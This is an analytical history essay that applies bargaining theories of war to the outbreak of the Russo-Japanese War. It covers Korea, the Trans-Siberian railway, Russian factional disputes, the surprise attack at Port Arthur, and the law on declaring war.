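Two places in Korea might have mattered this much. One was the southern coast, from which a Russian fleet could have threatened the straits and Japan's route to the mainland. Both governments had agreed to ban coastal works that endangered the straits, which largely dealt with that danger on paper. The other was the north, between the 39th parallel and the Yalu. An army already there could enter Manchuria without first landing at a frozen port and marching the length of the country. The neutral zone would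 have kept Japanese troops out of this area, and the two sides never agreed on it.

### Katsura's fear and his advice to the emperor

Prime Minister Katsura's fear that Russia would break an agreement is the most direct evidence that the commitment problem affected Japan's decision. Russia's failure to leave Manchuria and its timber venture on the Yalu had recently given him grounds for that fear.

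But distrust based on Russia's record differs from the commitment problem in the model, where Russia breaks its promise because it has become stronger. Russia stayed in Manchuria in April 1903 while the railway was still weak. Katsura could have distrusted the Russian government because of its record even if he had expected the balance of power never to change. Nobody could be sure who spoke for Russia, either, and a promise from Lamsdorff was less reliable if Viceroy Alekseev could obstruct it.

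The strongest evidence against premise 4 also comes from Katsura, the prime minister. On 24 January 1904, eleven days before the decision to fight, he told the emperor that war would be unnecessary if Russia accepted Japan's terms. If he had believed that Japan could not rely on any Russian promise, he should have said that acceptance would make no difference.

He may only have been tactful. By late January he had little hope that Russia would accept, so he lost nothing by making the statement, and it made the government look reasonable to the emperor. But it matches the cabinet's decision of 21 December, which Katsura had reported privately to Yamagata, a soldier who would not have needed such tact.

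Japan's own proposals also count against the idea that its leaders feared the railway above all. They recognised Russia's railway interests in Manchuria from their first draft onwards, and never asked Russia to cap the number of military trains or stop improving the line. The troop limits they proposed in August would not have removed the danger, because a well-built railway could have brought withdrawn soldiers back.

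### Whether Korea would have made up for the railway

Katsura's fear and his advice to the emperor are compatible if he thought that Japan's terms would be self-enforcing. With a free hand in Korea, Japan would not have had to rely on Russia's word. It could have stationed troops there in peacetime, stocked depots and built a railway to the Yalu. Russia could then have broken the agreement only by attacking an army already in place. Handing over such territory is much more credible than making a promise, because the stronger side cannot take it back just by changing its mind.

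In the model, such a settlement raises p2. Suppose that the railway and the new battleships would have reduced Japan's chances from 0.5 to 0.35 within a year. With d at 0.9, Japan would fight. If holding Korea restored eight or nine percentage points, p2 would be back above 0.43 and Japan could accept peace. The numbers are invented, but they show that holding Korea needed to offset only part of Russia's growth for a bargain to remain possible.

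On land, it seems plausible that holding Korea would not have made up for a better Russian railway. The Japanese army's great advantage in 1904 was that it could act before Russian reinforcements arrived, and a better railway would have reduced that advantage. A garrison in northern Korea would have restored some of it by saving the weeks needed to ship an army and march it north, but would not have offset a line that could bring 50,000 or more riflemen a month, year after year. Japan still could not have sustained a long war against Russia at full strength, with or without Korea.

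Holding Korea would have helped Japan much less at sea than on land. A garrison on the Yalu would have depended on supplies and reinforcements from Japan, and the new Russian battleships could have threatened the sea routes that carried them. If Japan had lost control of the sea, a large army in Korea might even have been a liability. A Japanese naval officer could reasonably have thought that the January terms left the main danger untouched, even if a general thought they removed most of it.

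Outside powers might have enforced a weaker settlement. In 1890 Yamagata wanted several governments to guarantee Korea's neutrality. Such a guarantee would have worked somewhat like the computer in Quek's game, by penalizing a broken promise or making one impossible. Kojong's government was still pursuing neutrality in 1903. But none of the proposals Japan and Russia exchanged provided for a guarantor, and Japan wanted Korea for itself.

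Russia also faced a commitment problem, because it could not rely on Japan's promises. Japan was willing to call Manchuria outside its sphere of interest, but a Japanese army on the Yalu with a railway behind it could have crossed the river whatever Tokyo had signed. The more Korea strengthened Japan, the more exposed the Russians in Manchuria would be. Lamsdorff's insistence on a neutral zone and a ban on the strategic use of Korea makes sense given this danger. He wanted Japan to have Korea without the military power that would have let it stop worrying about Russia's promises.

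## Why Russia neither conceded nor prepared

Lamsdorff had good reason to worry about Japanese troops on the Yalu. Russia's decision to risk war in 1903 is harder to explain, because its leaders also believed that delay would help them. Nicholas II called time Russia's best ally. Kuropatkin, the war minister, expected Russia to be ready by May 1904, though in his memoirs he put it at two or three years from the end of 1903. On either forecast Russia stood to gain by waiting, even if it had to make concessions to delay a war.

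### Four ways to buy time

A rising state that fears an early attack can concede for now, slow its build-up, reinforce quickly or deter its rival. Russia tried some of these, but none thoroughly.

| Option | What Russia could have done | What Russia did |
|---|---|---|
| Concede for now | Accept Japan's terms in Korea, or leave southern Manchuria | Gave way on Japan's right to advise Korea, but kept the neutral zone and stayed in Manchuria |
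| Slow the build-up | Give up Port Arthur, or keep new battleships in Europe | Went on improving the railway and sending ships |
| Reinforce quickly | Fill the garrisons before the talks failed | Sent some troops and ships, but refused in October to strengthen Vladivostok |
| Deter | Convince Japan that it would lose a war | Took a firm line in the talks without the forces to support it |

The options also interfere with each other. Reinforcements make a rising state safer once they arrive, but until then they give its rival a reason to attack sooner. A slower build-up reassures the rival by giving up some of the growth that made waiting attractive. Korea was also hard to concede temporarily, because Russia could not easily have taken it back.

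Kuropatkin argued for concessions twice that autumn. On 28 October 1903 he advised the tsar to end the military occupation of southern Manchuria and confine Russian activity to the north. He reasoned that if Russian troops stayed away from the Korean border, Japan would see that Russia did not mean to take Korea as well, and would probably not occupy the peninsula or greatly enlarge its army. If the troops remained in the south, he thought Japan would occupy southern Korea and arm, and Russia would have to keep up by weakening its defences in Europe.

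On 6 December he went much further. He proposed that Russia return Port Arthur and the rest of the leased territory to China and sell the southern branch of the railway, in exchange for special rights in northern Manchuria and about £25 million. He told the tsar that Russia's economic interests there were negligible, and that a war whose purpose the people did not understand would help the revolutionaries at home. The proposal, which was not adopted, would have been a concession and would also have slowed the build-up, since Russia would have given up its forward naval base.

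Admiral Alekseev, the viceroy who directed Russia's side of the negotiations from Port Arthur, preferred deterrence. He thought one concession would lead to another, so yielding was more likely than firmness to lead to war. According to a Russian newspaper article of July 1905 that Kuropatkin reprints, he also proposed attacking the Japanese at sea if they landed troops at Incheon, at Nampo or at the mouth of the Yalu. His reasoning was not foolish, because a government that gives way in one dispute may encourage others to press it elsewhere. Fearon treats this fear for reputation as a rational motive for refusing a deal. But a policy of firmness needs an army and a fleet that can carry out the threat, and Kuropatkin admitted, "We made demands, but we had no intention of using weapons to enforce them."

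Kuropatkin also recalls that Russians thought it was up to them whether there would be a war. This belief largely explains why Russia neither conceded nor prepared. A government that expects no attack has little reason to make concessions to keep the peace or to rush troops across Siberia in winter.

### What Japan could not safely reveal

Russian leaders thought that Japan would not attack. Fearon explains this by private information, meaning what one side knows about its own strength or resolve and the other does not, and he uses the war as his main example of it.

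He begins by asking why two governments might disagree about who would win a war. Emotion can bias them, war can be too complicated for them to reason about in the same way, or they can know different things. Only the last reason is fully rational in his sense, since two perfectly rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate. But private information alone does not explain a war, because each government should realise that the other knows things it does not, and both could gain by sharing what they know. So something must also stop them from telling each other the truth.

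Not knowing an opponent's strength can lead to war. Suppose that Russia and Japan are dividing a prize worth $100 and that war would cost each $10. Russia does not know whether Japan is strong, with a 50% chance of winning, or weak, with a 30% chance. A strong Japan can expect 0.5 × $100 − $10 = $40 from fighting, and a weak one $20. If Russia offers $40, Japan accepts whether it is strong or weak, and Russia keeps $60. If Russia offers $20, a weak Japan accepts and Russia keeps $80, but a strong Japan fights and leaves Russia with $40 on average.

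Let q be the probability Russia assigns to Japan being weak. The low offer is worth 80q + 40(1 − q), or 40 + 40q, which is more than $60 when q is above 0.5. If Russia were 90 per cent sure that Japan was weak, it would expect $76 from the low offer and would knowingly accept a one-in-ten risk of war. If Japan turned out to be strong, the two would fight and end up with $40 each on average, although an even split would have given each $50.

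Japan could not remove Russia's doubt just by saying it was strong, because a weak Japan would have said the same to get a better offer. Such statements therefore convey little information unless they involve some sacrifice or risk. Fearon lists five common ways to take on that burden: building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad, and making public threats that would hurt leaders politically at home if they backed down. War can still follow, because a government may have to run a real risk of war to show that it is serious.

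In Fearon's account, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, and most European observers agreed. Japan's chief of staff gave his own side a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. These estimates could not both be right, and Fearon attributes much of the difference to things only the Japanese knew. Their intelligence service had given them a clear picture of Russian weaknesses in the region and helped them plan an offensive. They also knew far better than any European power how a decade of training and reform had changed their army, which had little experience against major opponents.

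Most historians agree that Japan's leaders were willing to compromise, so Fearon argues that they would have liked Russia to know how strong Japan was. But they could not explain how they expected to win without helping Russia prepare for the attack. He concludes that the Russians refused to make concessions largely because they believed Japan would not dare to fight, and that Japan had no safe way to correct that belief.

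### The warnings Russia already had

Streich and Levy argue that Japan was hiding less than Fearon suggests. Russian intelligence was fairly accurate, they say, but Russia's leaders discounted it because of racial contempt, overconfidence and rivalry between factions. On this view, Russia's mistake was a case of bias, which Fearon excludes from a rational explanation of war.

Russian estimates of the Japanese army only partly support Streich and Levy. Vannovskii, the Russian military attaché in Tokyo, thought that Japan could mobilise 358,000 men, while other attachés put the number at 634,000. The count with all reserves was 850,000. If all three figures cover the same classes of reservist, Vannovskii missed more than half of the army and his colleagues about a quarter. Russian officials therefore had an estimate fairly close to the full count, but also a much lower and more reassuring one.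 In the example above, an official who gave the two reports equal weight and took the higher one to mean a strong Japan would have put q at 0.5. The low offer is no longer worth the risk at that value, so he would have needed a reason to prefer Vannovskii's figure to go on making it.

The naval war games of 1902–1903 are better evidence for Streich and Levy's argument. Russian officers played out a war against Japan, the Japanese side won, and the report on the games advised concessions. The players did not need Japan's secret plans, because anyone could count both countries' warships. The games show that officers using Russian information could see the danger and reach the same political conclusion that Kuropatkin reached a year later. The Japanese victory was not a forecast, however, because the result of a war game depends on its organisers' assumptions.

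On the quality of Japan's soldiers, though, Fearon has the stronger argument. He notes that the British, Japan's allies by then, knew more than other Europeans about its army's capability and organisation. Closer contact with the army would have made less difference if prejudice were the whole explanation. Ian Nish, whom Fearon quotes, writes that many Russians derided the Japanese army, but suggests that the army may have encouraged this by deliberately concealing its strength. Secrecy and contempt could have worked together, since an official who already thinks little of an army has no reason to look for what it may be hiding.

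Not everyone in St Petersburg held Japan in contempt. In his October memorandum Kuropatkin wrote that Japan could quickly put 150,000 to 180,000 well-trained men into Korea or Manchuria without drawing heavily on its population. He calculated that if Japan kept as large a share of its people under arms as Germany did, it could eventually field a million men in wartime. He also warned that unless Russia followed a victory on the mainland by invading the home islands, Japan would wait for a European war and strike again. Yet in December he told the tsar that Russia would emerge from a war with Japan "with victory and glory". He may have been flattering the tsar, but his case for giving up Port Arthur rested on the cost of a war and unrest at home, not on the risk of defeat.

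Russian leaders' worst mistake was misjudging Japan's willingness to fight, which they could have assessed without secret information. They assumed that a weaker country would not attack a stronger one. But a country that expects to become weaker still may accept even odds now, and Russians who said time favoured them were predicting that decline. Japan had also taken several of the steps on Fearon's list of costly signals. It had enlarged its army, signed an alliance with Britain and, at the end of December, bought two armoured cruisers. A Russian official could have read these steps as pressure in the negotiations, but they should at least have made him less confident that Japan was bluffing.

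### Who spoke for Russia

By 1903 several men were running separate policies in the Far East, so Japan had trouble deciding which Russians to believe. Kuropatkin describes the men's quarrels in detail.

Sergei Witte, the finance minister, controlled more than 1,300 miles of railway in Manchuria, the port of Dalny, the Russo-Chinese Bank, a merchant fleet and armed river steamers. He had his own representatives in Peking and Seoul, and commanded a railway guard as large as an army corps, for which he bought guns abroad without consulting the war ministry. Alexander Bezobrazov, a retired official who promoted the timber concessions on the Yalu, wanted to use the timber company as a screen against a Japanese attack. He asked Alekseev to send 600 soldiers into Korea in civilian clothes and to recruit 3,000 Manchurian bandits. Alekseev refused some of these requests but sent 150 mounted riflemen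 to the Yalu and Cossacks with guns to the area behind it.

In April 1903 Witte, Lamsdorff and Kuropatkin opposed Bezobrazov at a special council. The tsar seemed to take their side, saying that war with Japan was very undesirable and that the timber company must be purely commercial, with foreign partners and no army officers. But that same spring Alekseev stopped the withdrawal from southern Manchuria. By Kuropatkin's account, the war ministry had already built barracks farther east for the departing troops, and they had left the city of Mukden before Russian forces reoccupied it. He says nobody had properly explained Alekseev's reasons, though the change coincided with Bezobrazov's first visit to the region. On 20 May Witte announced that he no longer disagreed with Bezobrazov on the essentials.

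Kuropatkin, Alekseev, Bezobrazov and the Russian ministers to China and Korea then met at Port Arthur in early July. They agreed that Russia should not annex even northern Manchuria or occupy any part of Korea. They also looked into the timber company, which employed 9 senior agents, 97 or 98 army reservists, some 200 Chinese and about 900 Koreans. Madritov, a lieutenant-colonel of the General Staff, managed it unofficially. The council decided that the company must have no serving officers, and even Bezobrazov signed. Kuropatkin told Madritov to choose between the company and his commission, and Madritov gave up his commission. The Japanese across the river would have seen the same man running the same business. Alekseev had the authority to withdraw the soldiers from the area but left them there.

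In August the tsar made Alekseev viceroy, which surprised the war minister, Kuropatkin. Kuropatkin asked to resign and went on leave. He writes that in September the tsar firmly ordered Alekseev to avoid war and set no limit on the concessions he could make. That month, according to the 1905 newspaper article, Alekseev called Japan's proposal "quite an impossible pretension" and insisted that Russia should stay in Manchuria. On 23 October the tsar noted on a letter from Kuropatkin that the alarm in the Far East seemed to be subsiding.

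These disputes made Russian assurances hard to believe even when they were sincere. Lamsdorff could truthfully say that Russia wanted peace and had no designs on Korea, but he did not command the troops on the Yalu. A withdrawal from Mukden would have been much more convincing than his word, because a government planning to seize Korea would not have wanted to withdraw. When Alekseev reoccupied the city, he gave Japan evidence of bad faith instead. To Tokyo, Russia's conflicting policies looked much like a deliberate plan to delay while the army dug in, and Russia's slow replies that autumn supported this suspicion.

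Nearly all of this inside account comes from Kuropatkin, who was defending himself. In his introduction he promises to refute conclusively the charges against the war ministry: that the army was not ready, that the ministry did nothing to prevent the war, and that the commanders wasted what they had. Blaming Alekseev and Bezobrazov helps his defense, but he also has to explain why his army was unprepared for a war he had warned of so often. He was less conciliatory than his memoranda suggest, because he wanted northern Manchuria within Russia's sphere "in some way or the other", while Japan was asking Russia to respect China's territory there.

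Kuropatkin's warnings are nevertheless genuine, at least in outline. In June 1905 a hostile writer named Roslavlev accused him in the press of having given in to Bezobrazov at Port Arthur out of fear. As evidence, Roslavlev quoted at length from Kuropatkin's August 1903 report to the tsar, in which Kuropatkin said that the timber venture could bring war with Japan. Roslavlev had no reason to invent evidence of Kuropatkin's foresight. Kuropatkin's statements about what the tsar wanted are less reliable, because a loyal general would naturally present a peace-loving emperor let down by his subordinates. Nicholas did say he wanted to avoid war, but he also appointed Alekseev, kept him in charge of the talks and passed over the proposals that might have ended the dispute.

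### The bargain that Rosen accepted

Many political scientists now understand war as a failure of bargaining, which Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, contrast with the older picture of states simply seeking victory. Vasquez and Owsiak, however, call the 1904 war unnecessary and regard it as a failure of rational bargaining theory itself. They argue that conditions favoured a deal and that an obvious exchange was available. Rosen and his Japanese counterpart agreed to it at one point, but Alekseev and later the tsar overruled Rosen. Vasquez and Owsiak give several reasons for the failure, but put much of the blame on Russian domestic politics, because hard-liners held the highest positions.

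This is a serious objection to the account of Russia as a single player estimating Japan's strength. If Russia had been one, an envoy who found terms acceptable to both sides would have solved the problem. In 1903, officials in Port Arthur and St Petersburg who had other priorities could still reject those terms. It is less clear that the episode refutes Fearon's theory. Fearon states in a note that his explanations treat each state as one rational actor. He leaves out wars that leaders start because they enjoy the benefits while others suffer the harm, although he considers such causes very important in practice. The quarrel among Russian officials is therefore better evidence of how much the theory omits than of an error in its reasoning.

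Rosen's exchange might have brought only a truce. A chapter on the war in a history of strategy edited by Duyvesteyn and Heuser (2025) describes both sides as seeing a zero-sum contest in which any compromise was temporary. The drafts of 1903 and 1904 give this view some support. The two governments came close to trading Manchuria for Korea in general terms but could not agree on the military use of Korea, which would affect how strong each side was in the next dispute.

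The other reading is that shifting power was necessary for the war but not sufficient. It clearly was not sufficient. Russia was already building its railway in 1898, when the two governments settled their differences with the Nishi-Rosen agreement, but this is weak evidence because Japan had not finished rearming and could hardly have chosen war. Late 1903 is better evidence because Japan was ready and knew that Russia was growing stronger, yet still made offers. Those offers failed because Russia refused them, and Vasquez and Owsiak attribute the refusal to hard-liners.

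It is harder to say whether Japan would have attacked without the shift in power. If Japan had expected the balance of forces to be no worse in 1906, it could have kept talking even after the hard-liners rejected the same terms, and waited for Bezobrazov to lose favour or for the tsar to listen to Kuropatkin. Each month of Russian delay would have cost Japan money without reducing its chance of winning. But in January 1904 Russia had new battleships on the way and more trains running across Manchuria, so delay did reduce that chance. On this reasoning, Russian politics prevented an agreement, and the shift in power made Japan unwilling to wait for one. However, the Japanese cabinet did not mention a shift in power in its decision of 21 December to fight over Korea if Russia refused its terms, so Japan might have gone to war anyway.

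Better information in St Petersburg would probably have helped, at least for a while. Powell complains that explanations based on missing information give an odd reading of some historical cases, and an explanation of this war that stopped at Russia's ignorance would be odd too. A tsar who believed the report on the war games would have had good reason to give Japan what it asked for in Korea in 1903, and equally good reason to keep building the railway and the fleet. Katsura told the emperor that he would have accepted such an offer, but Katsura would still have had to judge each year whether Russia meant to keep to it.

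## The decision of 4 February and the surprise attack

On the afternoon of 4 February 1904, five genrō and five ministers met before the emperor and decided to break off the talks and fight. They knew Japan might lose. Kaneko Kentarō, a politician whom the government soon sent to the United States, later recalled that the army saw only an even chance of defeating Russia and the navy expected to lose half its ships. Kaneko was not at the conference, and he told the story after Japan had won, when long odds made the victory more impressive. But his account agrees with the chief of staff's estimate, which Fearon reports.

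Ōyama's report of three days earlier had shown Japan well ahead on land, so 50-50 odds look low. But that lead would shrink with each month of fighting, and the navy's forecast was another reason to avoid a long war. If Japan lost half of its 14 battleships and armoured cruisers, it would have seven left to meet whatever Russia sent from the Baltic. Japan's leaders agreed that they could win only a short war.

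Nippon.com's *The Russo-Japanese War* repeats a story that the emperor opposed the war until just before it started. It also places the military's decision to fight in the autumn of 1903. If that is right, the military waited several months for the ministers to agree.

Ministers who accepted even odds must have thought the alternative was worse. They might have taken the same gamble to stop Russia from taking Korea or to avoid facing a stronger Russia in 1906, so the odds alone do not show what they feared most.

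### A war for limited aims

Japan could not conquer Russia, so it planned to win a limited war. Bose (2020), in *Russo-Japanese War*, uses the term for a war in which a state fits its effort to a limited aim and expects to end by negotiating. By December 1903, Japan planned to conquer Korea first and then operate north of the Yalu. The navy would destroy the Russian squadron at Port Arthur or keep it in harbour. One army would land at Incheon and march north through Korea, while others would land on the Liaodong peninsula, take Port Arthur and join the advance into Manchuria. Japan had to win its first battles before the railway could bring enough Russian troops to stop it.

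Bose explains the plan with the ideas of Julian Corbett, a British naval historian. Corbett argued that a weaker state can defeat a stronger one if the sea isolates the disputed territory. The weaker state takes the territory and then defends it, and the stronger one gives up when the land is no longer worth the effort of recovering. Korea suited this method because Japan could reach it by sea in a day or two, while Russia could reinforce its troops there only along a single railway track. But Corbett published his theory in 1911 and used this war as one of his examples, so the fit does not prove that Japanese planners reasoned the same way.

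In Bose's account, the army expected the first stage of a "short" war to last through the autumn of 1904 and the second to begin in early spring 1905. His timetable matches the actual campaign so closely that some of it may be hindsight.

The planners had done the least work on how the war would end. They wanted the United States to mediate once Japan had won some battles, and they chose Kaneko to prepare for this. According to Portsmouth Peace Treaty Process' *People, Part Two*, they picked him because he and President Theodore Roosevelt had both studied at Harvard, although the two men never met there. Kaneko went to the United States in March 1904. On 7 June he and the Japanese minister in Washington saw Roosevelt, who said he would mediate when the opportunity came.

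Yet Hirano, in *Political Strategies toward Ending the Sino-Japanese and Russo-Japanese Wars*, finds that Japan had not necessarily decided at the outset how to end the war. Komura drafted peace terms only in July, five months after the attack, and admitted in them that "it would be difficult to end the life of the enemy nation". In February, then, Japan's leaders had a mediator in mind but had not agreed what to ask for.

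### Why the navy struck without warning

The railway gave Japan a reason to fight soon, but hardly any reason to hide its intentions. If Japan had declared war a week before attacking, Russia could have brought in between 4,000 riflemen and 8,400 soldiers of all kinds in that week, at three military trains a day. Japan could have handled that addition to the roughly 145,000 already in the region.

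A week's notice would have hurt Japan far more at sea. Its armies had to cross in transports, which could not defend themselves against warships. Russia's Pacific fleet was divided between Port Arthur and Vladivostok, which Kottom puts 625 miles apart. The voyage between them was longer because ships had to go round Korea. Bose writes that the two squadrons together would have outnumbered the Japanese fleet. Counting only battleships and armoured cruisers, they would have had 11 against Japan's 12, which is still too close for an admiral with an army to escort. With a warning, the Russians could have tried to unite the squadrons or sent the ships at Port Arthur to look for the transports.

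Port Arthur was also an easy place to trap or damage a fleet. Large ships had trouble using the narrow channel from the inner harbour at low tide, and the port had few repair facilities, so a damaged battleship would be out of action for a long time. The Japanese navy prepared five old ships to sink in the channel, but in January 1904 it dropped the idea in favour of a night attack by destroyers. Admiral Tōgō Heihachirō, who commanded the fleet, wanted to keep his battleships safe, while the naval staff in Tokyo wanted to use them. They agreed that the destroyers would attack first and the whole fleet would follow in support.

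### From the broken talks to the declaration of war

The fleet left its base at Sasebo on the morning of 6 February. At four that afternoon in St Petersburg, about eleven at night in Tokyo, Kurino handed Lamsdorff two notes that ended the talks and broke off relations. In the first, Japan reserved the right to take "independent action as they may deem best to consolidate and defend their menaced position". Neither note mentioned war. Kurino planned to leave the Russian capital on the 10th, so anyone there judging by his travel plans would have expected a few more days of peace.

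The first troops landed at Chemulpo, the port of Incheon. A squadron under Rear Admiral Uriu escorted their transports there on 8 February. The Russian cruiser *Varyag* and gunboat *Korietz* were already in the harbour. That afternoon the *Korietz* set out for Port Arthur with dispatches and met the Japanese ships. The Japanese fired torpedoes, which missed, and the *Korietz* fired her guns and turned back. Each side later accused the other of shooting first. The soldiers went ashore that evening. They occupied Seoul the next day, according to the National Diet Library's *Russo-Japanese War*.

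On the morning of the 9th, Uriu told the Russian captains to leave by noon or he would attack them in the harbour. They steamed out, fought for about an hour against a much stronger squadron, and returned with the *Varyag* badly damaged. The crews then destroyed both ships so that Japan could not take them.

Meanwhile, ten Japanese destroyers were approaching Port Arthur. On the way they met Russian destroyers on patrol, which had orders not to start a fight and turned back to report. Two of the Japanese ships collided while avoiding them, and the rest lost formation. At about 12.28 a.m. on 9 February, the first four came up unseen to the Russian squadron anchored outside the harbour, and fired their torpedoes. The others arrived one by one, when the Russians were already alert. Three of the 16 torpedoes hit, damaging the cruiser *Pallada* and Russia's two best battleships in the Far East,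 the *Tsesarevich* and the *Retvizan*. Steel nets around the ships caught many of the others.

Tōgō held back his battleships partly because local spies told him the forts were on full alert, but few of the coastal batteries were ready to fire. He also sent a second group of destroyers to Dalny, where they found no warships. Both decisions made the surprise attack less effective.

In the morning Vice Admiral Dewa took four cruisers to inspect the damage. He saw three or four large ships listing or aground, drew no fire, and wrongly reported that the Russian fleet was paralysed. When Tōgō brought up his main force around noon, the Russian battleships had steam up and the shore guns joined in. Tōgō withdrew after about 20 minutes.

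| | Port Arthur | Chemulpo |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese ships | 6 battleships, 5 armoured cruisers, 4 smaller cruisers, about 15 destroyers | 1 armoured cruiser, 5 smaller cruisers, 8 torpedo boats |
| Russian ships | 7 battleships, 1 armoured cruiser, 5 smaller cruisers | 1 cruiser, 1 gunboat |
| Damage to Russia | 2 battleships and 1 cruiser torpedoed, several ships hit by shells, none lost | Both warships lost |
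| Damage to Japan | 4 battleships hit, none lost | None reported |
| Killed and wounded at Port Arthur | About 150 Russians and 90 Japanese | |

Japan declared war on 10 February. A year later, some contemporaries were already unsure of the order of events. *History of the First Year of the Japanese War* (1905), an anniversary summary in an American newspaper, dates the declaration to 11 February.

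### Why three torpedo hits were enough

The result was poor for a surprise attack on ships at anchor. The Japanese sank no ships at Port Arthur, and the Russians soon lost two there to their own mines. On 11 February the minelayer *Yenisei* struck one of the mines it had been laying and sank with 120 of its crew and the only chart of the minefield. The cruiser *Boyarin* went to investigate, hit another mine and sank two days later.

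The attack still gave Japan the lead in battleships. Russia had begun the night with seven to Japan's six and ended it with five fit for service. Its squadron now had good reason to stay near the shore guns, and Japan needed little more than that. Bose argues that Tōgō understood he could land an army without controlling the whole sea, as long as the Russian ships did not come out.

The troops at Chemulpo were going ashore before the destroyers fired their torpedoes at Port Arthur, so it was secrecy that protected the first landing. The damage at Port Arthur protected the larger forces that followed, and they landed without opposition. Bose counts eight Japanese divisions in Korea by 22 February, which must be too many, since the army had only 13 divisions in all and the force that crossed the Yalu at the end of April had three.

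It is uncertain how much of Russia's passivity was due to the attack. Japanese planners had expected the Russians to keep their ships in port anyway, as a standing threat that Japan could not ignore. If they were right, Japan could have landed in Korea without the torpedo attack, which served as a precaution. The Russian fleet remained a threat afterwards. On 24 February the Japanese navy returned to its earlier idea and tried to block the harbour entrance with five old steamers, but gunfire from the grounded *Retvizan* drove them off. Tōgō had to keep watching the port for most of the year, and in May he lost two battleships to mines outside it.

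### Whether Japan was preempting an attack

Many accounts call the attack preemptive, and there is some evidence that Japan's leaders feared a Russian strike. Ōyama had just received the telegram about Alekseev's powers. On 3 February Tokyo learned that the Port Arthur squadron had put to sea, but not where it was going. The squadron was on an exercise and returned the next day. News of its departure may have hastened the decision of 4 February, but the navy had been preparing its night attack since January.

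In the last week of January the two governments also questioned each other about troop movements. Lamsdorff had heard that Japan was sending soldiers and munitions to Korea. Komura denied it and asked whether Russia was massing troops on the Korean frontier. Lamsdorff said he did not believe it was. Komura may have asked because Japan expected an invasion within days, or because it wanted to add to its list of complaints.

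The stronger evidence suggests that Japan's leaders did not think a Russian attack was imminent. If they had, they would have had good reason to say so in public, because it would have been their best defence, but they did not. In the declaration of war (JACAR, *Imperial Edict on declaration of war against Russia*), the emperor accuses Russia of holding on to Manchuria, delaying the talks and building up its forces to make Japan give in, but not of preparing to attack. He says Japan was fighting for "guarantees for the future which We have failed to secure by peaceful negotiations".

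That phrase suits a preventive war better than a preemptive one, because it concerns the years ahead. But the guarantees may have been only the clauses on Korea that Russia had refused to sign. If so, a ruler who was not thinking about the railway could have used the same words. In any case, a public justification is weak evidence of motive.

It is now fairly clear that Russia did not mean to attack Japan. Itō Yukio, in an essay on the war and Japanese diplomacy, writes that historians increasingly agree on this. He rejects the popular view that Japan was cornered and fought as a last resort, which he finds in a best-selling novel by Shiba Ryōtarō and traces back to writings such as Prime Minister Katsura's memoirs. History News Network's *Finding sparks rethink of Russo-Japan War* describes papers showing that, shortly before the war, Tokyo ignored a tip that a Russian politician with a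 reputation for wanting war was proposing an alliance with Japan. The description fits Bezobrazov, the promoter of the Yalu timber concessions. By then he was a poor guide to what the tsar would do, and Japan had little reason to trust him, but his proposal makes it harder to believe that a Russian war party was about to attack.

The danger to the Japanese transports was real, and Alekseev had talked of attacking the Japanese at sea if they landed in Korea. But this danger would arise only once Japan had begun its own invasion. A state that disables an enemy's fleet so that it can invade safely is exploiting the advantage of moving first, not forestalling an attack. On this evidence, Japan's attack in February 1904 was not preemptive. The motive for the war could still have been preventive, even though the reason for the surprise was naval.

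### Korea's neutrality and the missing declaration

Kojong's government declared Korea neutral on 21 January 1904. Japanese troops landed there without its permission on 8 February and held Seoul the next day. On 23 February, with Japanese soldiers in the city, Korean ministers signed an agreement that let Japan occupy whatever places it needed for military purposes.

Lamsdorff protested to other governments that Japan had violated Korean neutrality and attacked the ships at Chemulpo before any declaration of war. Japan replied that it was fighting to preserve Korea's independence, that Korea had consented to the landing, and that Chemulpo was therefore no longer a neutral port as far as the two belligerents were concerned. The claim of consent is weak, because an agreement signed under occupation cannot show that Korea had agreed to be occupied. Japan contradicted its claim about Korean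 independence in August, when, as Hirano records, Katsura's government resolved to place Korea "for all practical purposes within the purview of Japan's sovereignty".

Japan had a better case on the lack of a declaration of war. It argued that breaking off relations and reserving the right to independent action gave Russia enough warning. About fifty hours passed between Kurino's visit to Lamsdorff and the first torpedo. No general treaty required a state to declare war before fighting, and many earlier wars had begun without a declaration. Russia itself had invaded Swedish Finland in 1808 before declaring war. Japan's critics could answer that Japan had not said in its notes that war was coming, and that its fleet had sailed before Lamsdorff received them. The emperor ordered his forces to fight "within the limits of the law of nations" in an edict issued two days after the fighting began.

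The dispute helped to change the law. In 1907 the Second Hague Peace Conference adopted a convention on the opening of hostilities, which bound its parties not to begin fighting without "previous and explicit warning", either a declaration of war that gave reasons or an ultimatum that threatened war if it was rejected. Japan's notes of 6 February would have failed this test because they were not explicit.

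The convention would have done little to protect the ships at Port Arthur, however. It set no minimum interval between the warning and the attack, so Japan could have complied by delivering an ultimatum that expired an hour before the destroyers arrived. In 1904 the Russians already had two days to bring their squadron into the harbour or send it to sea, but they left it at anchor outside.

Other conventions adopted at The Hague in 1907 declared neutral territory inviolable and barred belligerents from moving troops across it, which Japan had done in Korea. Kojong sent three envoys to the conference to appeal for his country. The delegates refused to seat them because Japan had controlled Korea's foreign relations since 1905.

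## What the railway did once the war began

Ōyama told the emperor on 1 February 1904 that the Trans-Siberian could not carry enough men for Russia to catch up in time. His prediction held for most of the first year. But the war led Russia to improve the railway much faster than it had in peacetime. By Kuropatkin's count, Russia had a million men in the Far East when the fighting ended.

### Rails on the ice

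Prince Khilkov, the minister of communications, reached Lake Baikal on 10 February, the day after the torpedoes hit the ships at Port Arthur. Workers had already laid more than two kilometres of track on the ice. According to Pashkov, Khilkov had ordered the rails and sleepers before he set out. The journey from the capital took several days, so he must have given the order before the war began.

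Cloman says the workers finished the track on 19 February. *The Rise of Rail-Power in War and Conquest* (Pratt, 1915), a British study of railways in wartime, gives 29 February, and Pashkov describes an opening ceremony on 1 March. The later dates are more likely, since Cloman himself says wagons began crossing only on 2 March.

The ice was more than a metre thick, but it kept cracking. Some cracks were 1.5 metres wide, and the moving ice snapped rails and tore out bolts. Workers learned where cracks usually formed and laid long, loose beams crosswise under the rails there, so the ice could shift without breaking the track. On 7 March a crack opened along the rails instead of across them. By 15 March it was more than 20 kilometres long, and workers had to move the track sideways by 7 to 20 metres.

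Horses pulled the wagons one at a time, 35 metres apart. More than 200 wagons crossed on some days, but the branch from Irkutsk could usually deliver only 125 to 150 a day.

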